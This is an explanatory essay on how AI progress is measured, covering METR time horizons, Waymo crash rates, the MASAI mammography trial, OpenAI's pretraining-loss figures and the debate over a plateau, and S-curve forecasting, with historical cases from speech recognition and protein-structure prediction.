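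Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about 99.99 percent accuracy per step and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about 99.95 percent. On a test of 1,000 single steps, they would average 0.1 and 0.5 mistakes, too few to tell the two models apart.

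The formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be undone, but real tasks often break both assumptions. Chains are shorter than the formula predicts when mistakes lead to more mistakes, as in this experiment, and longer when a system can check its work. Suppose a system gets 90 percent of steps right, detects nine out of ten of its mistakes and tries those steps again. About 1.1 percent of its steps are then wrong, and it has an even chance of completing 63 steps, compared with 6 or 7 without checking. Errors can also be concentrated in certain tasks. A system that fails every step of one task in ten and makes no mistakes on the others gets 90 percent of all steps right and completes 90 percent of its tasks, however long they are.

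The evaluator METR avoids these assumptions by measuring long tasks directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR's Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues, introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and that horizon was doubling roughly every seven months.

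Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR needed longer ones. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. These are largely software tasks, where a model can run its code and fix what fails, so progress may be slower in work without such a check.

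A 50 percent success rate is also far too low where mistakes are serious. If the error rate were constant, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 23 minutes. The actual figure could be lower, because the best model in the 2025 paper had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent reliability and about 15 minutes at 80 percent, compared with the 19 minutes that a constant error rate would have given.

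### Driverless cars

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis without a human driver in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
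| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of driving safety because crashes are so rare. If every mile were a test item and every injury crash an error, Waymo would score 99.99993 percent and human drivers 99.9996 percent.

The classifiers inside the car don't have to be nearly that accurate. A car detects a pedestrian in many successive images and with several kinds of sensor, so one misclassification seldom determines what the car does, and the car can slow down when the classification is uncertain. In some unusual situations it also contacts a human agent for advice, which is a form of selective prediction. Waymo's figures therefore measure the software and the people who assist it together.

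The result depends on the human baseline. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It raises the injury crash count to account for the 32 percent that people never report. The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it represents the drivers now on the road rather than a careful, sober driver. The comparison also includes little driving in snow, because none of the cities gets much.

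The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares crash rates for Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. The main difficulty was that driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Given the chance variation in a count of 64, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60 and 76 percent.

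Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies widely between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo's own figures show 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results cover different years and different kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts for the districts where its taxis drive, which IIHS didn't do. This raises the human rate for San Francisco, because people crash more often in dense districts. The adjustment is reasonable, but a city's result can depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

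Andrew Hawkins of The Verge reported in March 2026 that the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety had pointed out that 45 percent of Waymo's crashes involved no passengers. This probably lowers Waymo's injury rate somewhat, since an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. But airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which they opened fell by just as much.

A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion about the worst crashes. It put Waymo's rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that one crash made up a third of the evidence. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and pushed one of them into an empty, stationary Waymo. The rate also rests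 on only three crashes, which leaves so much room for chance that the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

The same uncertainty affects Waymo's best figure. A reduction of 95 percent, or 55 crashes, means Waymo had roughly three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Even if the expected number for Waymo were nine, the reduction would still be about 85 percent. Waymo's count could rise a little, because the company leaves a case open until it obtains the police report.

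Nobody can yet say the same about deaths. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025). A driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven fewer miles than that, and its record includes the fatal crash in San Francisco. If driverless cars reduced deaths by only 20 percent, they would have to drive nearly eight billion miles before the difference was statistically significant. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles to report deaths separately.

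The title of Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is therefore fair if "safer" means fewer deaths, but too sceptical about injuries. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, thinks that Waymo's claims are overstated and that it will take years to know the net effect. He also points out that even if the claims are true, they don't apply to other companies. Those companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

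Good average performance may not be enough to keep a self-driving service on the road. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's self-driving programme closed after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that Cruise's closed after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023.

### Breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence from medicine is the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results in *The Lancet*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, one radiologist read those with lower scores, two read those with the highest, and the program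 marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant and did not increase false alarms. For women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read, sensitivity was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Radiologists also did 44 percent less reading in the AI group.

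Both sensitivities are below 90 percent. Two radiologists missed about a quarter of the cancers, so a rule that medicine needs at least 90 percent accuracy would exclude them too. A new system should be compared with the care that patients would otherwise get. Because cancer is rare among the people screened, only about 30 percent of the positive results in the AI group were cancer, even with a specificity of 98.5 percent. The control group's figure was about 25 percent, and both percentages are calculated from the table.

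The benefit of the extra detections to patients is less certain. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better guide, because they include tumours that the screening missed and tumours that grew quickly afterwards. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference, about 82 cases against 93, could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening is no worse on this measure, and it did.

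The rates also imply that the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Some of the other 65 were probably tumours that the control group's next screening would find, in which case AI led to earlier treatment. Others may have been tumours that would never have caused symptoms, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, because the calculation includes only cancers that somebody found. Later screening rounds could show how many of each there were.

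When AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* appeared, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. The contrary evidence comes from other kinds of study. In a non-randomised 2015 study of more than 320,000 women, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared American mammograms read with and without an older generation of detection software. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without it, so hospitals had been paying for a tool that brought no measurable benefit. That software was much weaker than the program in MASAI.

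A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues is more relevant to today's systems because it tested whether radiologists catch a program's mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 45 percent.

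## A stall in language-model training and how it ended

Crashes per mile and missed cancers directly measure how well a system does its job. A language model has no single job, so its developers also track its pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts the next piece of unseen text. In 2024 and 2025, many people believed that pretraining had stalled. Figures OpenAI released in November 2026 show that its loss barely changed for almost three years, then began to fall several times faster.

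### Scoring a guess at the next word

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each token from the ones before it. Developers then score its predictions on text it hasn't trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The score for that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", and the loss is the average score over all positions.

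Here are invented probabilities for two models, counting each word as one token:

| Next word | Weaker model's probability | Score | Better model's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.30 | | 1.61 |

To turn a loss back into a probability, use

typical probability of the right token = e^(−loss).

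This gives 0.10 for the weaker model and 0.20 for the better one. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three probabilities multiplied together.) Both models might have given "you" the highest probability after "I really like". An accuracy test would then mark both wrong, but the better model would have a lower loss on that word because it gave "chocolate" four times the probability.

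Loss must have a floor somewhere above zero, because real text isn't predictable enough for a model to be certain of every token. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum" for no particular reason. The floor corresponds to E∞ in a scaling law, and the loss would flatten out near it. Until then, loss doesn't saturate as a test score does near 100 percent, because it registers small changes in probability at every position instead of counting right and wrong answers. It also can't be distorted by a faulty answer key, because the right answer is by definition the token that came next.

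Nobody knows how low a language model's loss can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that OpenAI named this unknown floor as one of four difficulties with using loss to track progress.

### The reports of a wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also falling short of the gains they had expected. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, had been one of the strongest believers in scaling, but he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that everyone was looking for the next thing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to the reports with a post that read "there is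 no wall". At the NeurIPS conference that December, Sutskever attributed the plateau to a limited supply of data, saying that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and that developers had reached "peak data".

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model at the time, and developers paid 15 to 30 times as much to use it as to use GPT-4o. It scored 138 on Epoch AI's index, well above GPT-4o's 129 but below the 143 of o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

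Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) considered two explanations for the disappointing results. Developers might have run out of reasonably good text, or training on more of it might bring little benefit. The public evidence was consistent with both. But Redwood Research found GPT-4.5 substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, and suspected that the model had received little effective reinforcement learning.

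GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after more than a year of high expectations. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Its index score of 150 was only three points above that of o3, which was less than four months old, though it was 24 points above that of GPT-4, released in 2023. In September, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had taken less computing to train than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 did not test the returns to larger models, and its lukewarm reception was poor evidence about them.

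### Loss on OpenAI's own code

Until OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal loss figures on 22 November 2026, outsiders had to judge pretraining from finished products, which mix the effects of several stages of training. Pachocki (2026) admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures show competitors where the company stands. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, and OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

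overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column translates them with the formula above, since Raschka gives the natural logarithm as the unit.

| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 0.47 |
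| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.51 |

The gain from 0.40 to 0.47 took more than three years of work and is larger than it may seem, because it compounds over a longer text. A passage of 100 tokens becomes e^15, or about three million, times as probable. The improvement is also concentrated in the harder tokens, since much of any program, such as closing brackets, is easy to predict. If 70 percent of the tokens were already certain, the whole gain would come from the other 30 percent, where the typical probability would rise from about 0.05 to 0.08.

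The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

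The factor of seven is less certain than the change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR estimates it at between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

GPT-4.5 is the exception to the flat stretch. Its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. GPT-4.5 convinced many people that larger pretraining runs had stopped working, even though it had lowered the loss. It disappointed them because reasoning models with less impressive pretraining were cheaper and better at difficult problems.

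This matters because a scaling law predicts loss from compute and data, not from the date. A line that stays flat for three years could mean that OpenAI used far more compute without any gain, or that it used most of it for something else. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would settle the question. Without that chart, the low loss of GPT-4.5 is the best available sign that a larger training run still improved the model.

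### Better models with the same loss

OpenAI's models improved substantially during the flat stretch. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.2 scores 153, although their losses were almost the same. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, used OpenAI's models to illustrate this in a reply to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, but stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for two more models and describes the scores as Anthropic's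 internal ones, which would explain why they differ slightly from Epoch AI's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score in Kaplan's comparison | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 | 138 |

On a test like ARC-AGI, an increase from 127 to 149 would raise the expected score from about 2 percent to nearly 70 percent. Yet someone who tracked only the loss would have seen no progress between GPT-4o and o3, and would have ranked GPT-4.5 above both.

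This is because the two stages train different things. The loss measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote. Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes when solving a problem, including whether it tries a second approach or checks its answer. A model can get much better at solving problems without getting better at guessing which variable name a programmer chose. Pachocki also acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its loss.

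Much of the recent progress seems to have come from this second source. In Epoch AI's trends, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with only 6 for models without such training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models. Ordinary models still kept improving while Sutskever and others were talking about a plateau.

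A newer estimate comes from models with downloadable weights, whose loss anyone can measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov calculated how fast reasoning models gain ability when the underlying model's loss stays the same. They improved 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether the loss was measured on code, web pages or other text, so it is less likely to depend on the choice of test data. Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a complete halt in pretraining progress would roughly halve the pace of AI progress.

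Ivanov made the calculation because Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risk of teaching models unwanted behaviour. A limit would also make future charts harder to interpret. If developers agreed to hold their loss at 0.70, for example, the line would be flat whether or not more pretraining could lower it.

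### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by combining the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime with a larger supply of computing. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five or six months. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another, larger run.

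A simple calculation makes the catch-up explanation more plausible. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76, or roughly 0.04 a year on average. That is faster than METR's old trend but only about a quarter as fast as the new one. If OpenAI had released its improvements as it found them, the chart might have shown a fairly steady decline instead of a dramatic bend. The explanation is weakened by its reliance on guesses about OpenAI's internal schedule, but it does predict that the fall should slow once the stored-up ideas and spare computing have been used.

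Another explanation is that AI has begun to speed up research on its own pretraining. *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article, cites an OpenAI report from 18 November. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help. By October, they completed 46 percent. One researcher who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another researcher's idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change.

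These reports make it likely that AI helped with the later models, but they don't explain the start of the acceleration. GPT-5.3 came out in February 2026, so OpenAI must have finished its pretraining before then, when agents were presumably completing fewer than a quarter of such tasks. The estimated speedup also seems too small. METR estimated that research at Anthropic had only about doubled in pace. Even if research at OpenAI also went twice as fast, that alone would not make the loss fall seven times as fast unless each unit of research effort had started to lower the loss by much more than before.

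Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that part of the recent speed-up in AI abilities came from progress becoming easier, for example because reinforcement learning turned out to work so well, rather than from extra research effort by people or AI. The less of the speed-up someone credits to AI's help, the more they should conclude that research effort now brings higher returns. In either case, Davidson argues, the faster progress is a reason to raise one's estimate of some part of the feedback between AI and AI research. The catch-up story weakens this argument as it applies to pretraining, because a burst of progress that draws on two years of saved work doesn't require higher returns.

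The bend may also be partly an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. One possible cause is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the chart may not correct for this. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, likewise objects that the vocabulary and the choice of text can change the figure even if the models are equally capable.

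Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens, and their scores add up to 910, for a loss of 0.91. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary has more long tokens, so it might split the same code into 950. A model that predicts the code equally well would still have a total of 910, but its loss would be 0.96 because the total is divided by fewer tokens. A model that had improved by 5 percent would therefore look no better than GPT-4. This could have hidden some improvement during the flat years, but it can't explain why the loss fell throughout 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

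OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, but all 13 models were tested on the same code, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard sample would largely cancel out when they are compared. A more serious concern is that the sample is code. Raschka mentions that some pretraining gains come from working out how much code to include in the training data. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, the loss on code would fall even if the models had not become better at predicting anything else.

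### Anthropic's curve

Data from a second company, Anthropic, help to separate these explanations. Kaplan's article includes Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model to unreleased ones, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. Anthropic's earlier progress is the strongest evidence against a general limit, because Anthropic should have stalled too if good text had run out or the method itself had reached its limit. It also fits the catch-up explanation, since a company that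 hadn't paused had less to catch up on.

The catch-up explanation doesn't account for why Anthropic's loss started falling faster. Neither does an error in OpenAI's measurements, since Anthropic uses its own data. AI-assisted research, better chips or larger budgets could have affected both companies, but the two curves alone aren't enough to distinguish between these causes.

The companies' abilities also accelerated at different times. In a November 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous LessWrong writer looked at each company's best scores on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but because the leading company changed in between, it is easy to think the whole field sped up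 twice and became four times as fast.

The writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's progress may have accelerated simply because the company benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents weren't good enough then. This is a reasonable challenge to METR's view that AI's help explains most of Anthropic's faster progress. But nostalgebraist acknowledges that the scores are sparse and noisy, and the similar doublings at the two companies could have different causes.

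### Why test scores show no matching break

METR found no acceleration in early 2026 in either Epoch AI's index or its own METR Capability Index, although the models' abilities might be expected to improve faster if the loss began falling seven times as fast then. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 19 points between December 2025 and November 2026, which is somewhat more than the usual 14 a year but far from a sevenfold change. Epoch AI also revised the scale during that period.

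In a note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Benchmarks usually let a model write as much as it needs, so its score can rise through better use of those tokens even if its loss stays the same. For OpenAI's models, most of the progress in 2024 and 2025 would have come from better use of long reasoning, and in 2026 more of it would have come from pretraining. Overall progress could then be fairly steady even though the rate of improvement in one of the two changed sharply.

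METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Some evidence fits it. In a study of 10 November, OpenAI found that as the loss falls, models get better at complex reasoning without writing out their steps. GPT-6 Astra also scored high on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning setting at "none". A direct test would be to compare all 13 models on the same problems, allowing each the same small number of tokens. If METR is right, the break of early 2026 should be much easier to see in that comparison.

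Ability may also not improve steadily as loss falls. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, with little success. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in the staff's chat channels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, but the curve doesn't show what a model with that loss will be able to do.

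## How to tell a plateau from a lull

A plateau is a stall that more effort of the same kind won't end, while a lull ends when the inputs or the methods change. On a chart of scores over time, the two look the same until the lull is over. Until 2026, for example, nobody could have told from OpenAI's nearly flat loss curve that it was about to drop.

### Speech recognition and protein structures

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead in *Rest in Peas*. Fortner wrote that accuracy on ordinary conversation had stopped improving in 2001, at about 80 percent, while people could reach 98 percent. More data and computing made no difference, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University still found no improvement in 2006. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its money elsewhere. Fortner argued that the sound of speech doesn't carry enough information,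 even with statistics from enormous amounts of text, so a machine would first have to understand language.

*Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply in the trade magazine *Speech Technology*, compared this to calling aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't take people to the moon. The comparison is a fair defence of the products of 2010, but it isn't a reason to expect better accuracy.

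The stall was less complete than Fortner thought. Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of words a program gets wrong, omits or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that the best error rates in two DARPA evaluations were 19.3 percent in 2000 and 15.2 percent in 2004. If the two results are comparable, the error rate fell by about a fifth during the supposed stall.

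Speech recognition programs of the time had two main parts. One kept track of which speech sounds can follow which, and the other used a mixture of bell curves to score how well each slice of audio matched each sound. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network. On recorded phone calls, the word error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, a reduction of about a third. A later talk, *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013), dates the first success of this combination to 2010, the year of the obituary.

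The old method was also still improving with more data. A 2012 review by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues lists a bell-curve system that reached 18.6 percent on the same calls, but it needed about 2,000 hours of training recordings, while the neural network used 309.

By 2016, Microsoft was reporting that its program had drawn level with people. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) measured professional transcribers on two sets of phone calls, and Microsoft's program beat them by 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. IBM disagreed a few months later in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), because its own transcribers did much better:

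| Word error rate | Calls between strangers (Switchboard) | Calls between family and friends (CallHome) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's program | 5.5% | 10.3% |

According to *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021), Microsoft had mixed the recordings into its transcribers' normal work, while IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment. Human accuracy depends heavily on effort. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites error rates of 4.1 to 4.5 percent for very careful transcription and 9.6 percent for quick transcription.

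In 2021 another IBM team reached an error rate of 5.0 percent on Switchboard with only about 300 hours of training recordings. The bell-curve method, trained on about the same amount, had an error rate of 23.6 percent on the same test in 2011. The IBM team thought its best system, which used more data, had practically reached the benchmark's limit. Results on this test don't carry over to all speech, though. Whisper, a general-purpose program that OpenAI released in 2022 without tuning it to these calls, had an error rate of 13.8 percent on Switchboard.

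Protein-structure prediction has a similar history. Every two years since 1994, researchers in a contest named CASP have predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, with scores from 0 to 100. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed at about 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. One early sign of this improvement came between 2014 and 2016, when the best program's precision at predicting which parts of a protein touch each other rose from 27 to 47 percent.

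These cases can't show how often stalls end, because people remember them for their endings. Some stalls last, such as the one in the airspeed record for jet aircraft, which has stood at about 3,500 kilometres per hour since 1976. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander attributes this to a lack of will to develop anything faster.

### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

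Many forecasts of a plateau come from fitting an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The usual formula is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* the growth rate, and *t₀* the turning point, at which the curve has reached half its ceiling and starts to slow down. Long before the turning point, the exponential term is so large that the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula becomes

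y ≈ (L × e^(−k·t₀)) × e^(kt).

This is ordinary exponential growth. Early data determine *k* and the product in brackets, but a high ceiling with a late turning point gives the same product as a low ceiling with an early one. Here are two curves that both start out doubling every year:

| Year | Ceiling 100, turning point in year 10 | Ceiling 800, turning point in year 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
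| 4 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 50 | 89 |
| 13 | 89 | 400 |
| 20 | 100 | 794 |

The two curves differ by less than 6 percent until year 6, so measurements with errors of 10 percent couldn't tell them apart, even though one ends up eight times as high as the other.

Exact measurements would distinguish these two, but only because both follow the same formula. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives a family of S-curves that grow at the full rate until they reach half their ceiling, then slow down. Curves from this family with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical at first, so even with perfect early data, no one could tell them apart.

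They also found that fitted curves tend to err in one direction, usually putting the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters have kept announcing an imminent peak while production rose. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) cites a rule of thumb from drug research that such a fit should be distrusted unless the data reach at least 95 percent of the maximum, when there is little growth left to forecast.

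METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, are a recent example. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the data up to November 2025 and put its turning point at 6 June 2025. METR's estimates for the leading models released just before and after that date were about 1.5 and 1.8 hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of about twice that, between three and four hours. The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair, because METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons.

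*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. METR had moved to new tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Ge and colleagues had offered their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

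The growth rate is the part of such a curve that can be estimated reliably from data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Even a reliable growth rate does not show when growth will stop.

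### The gap before the next curve

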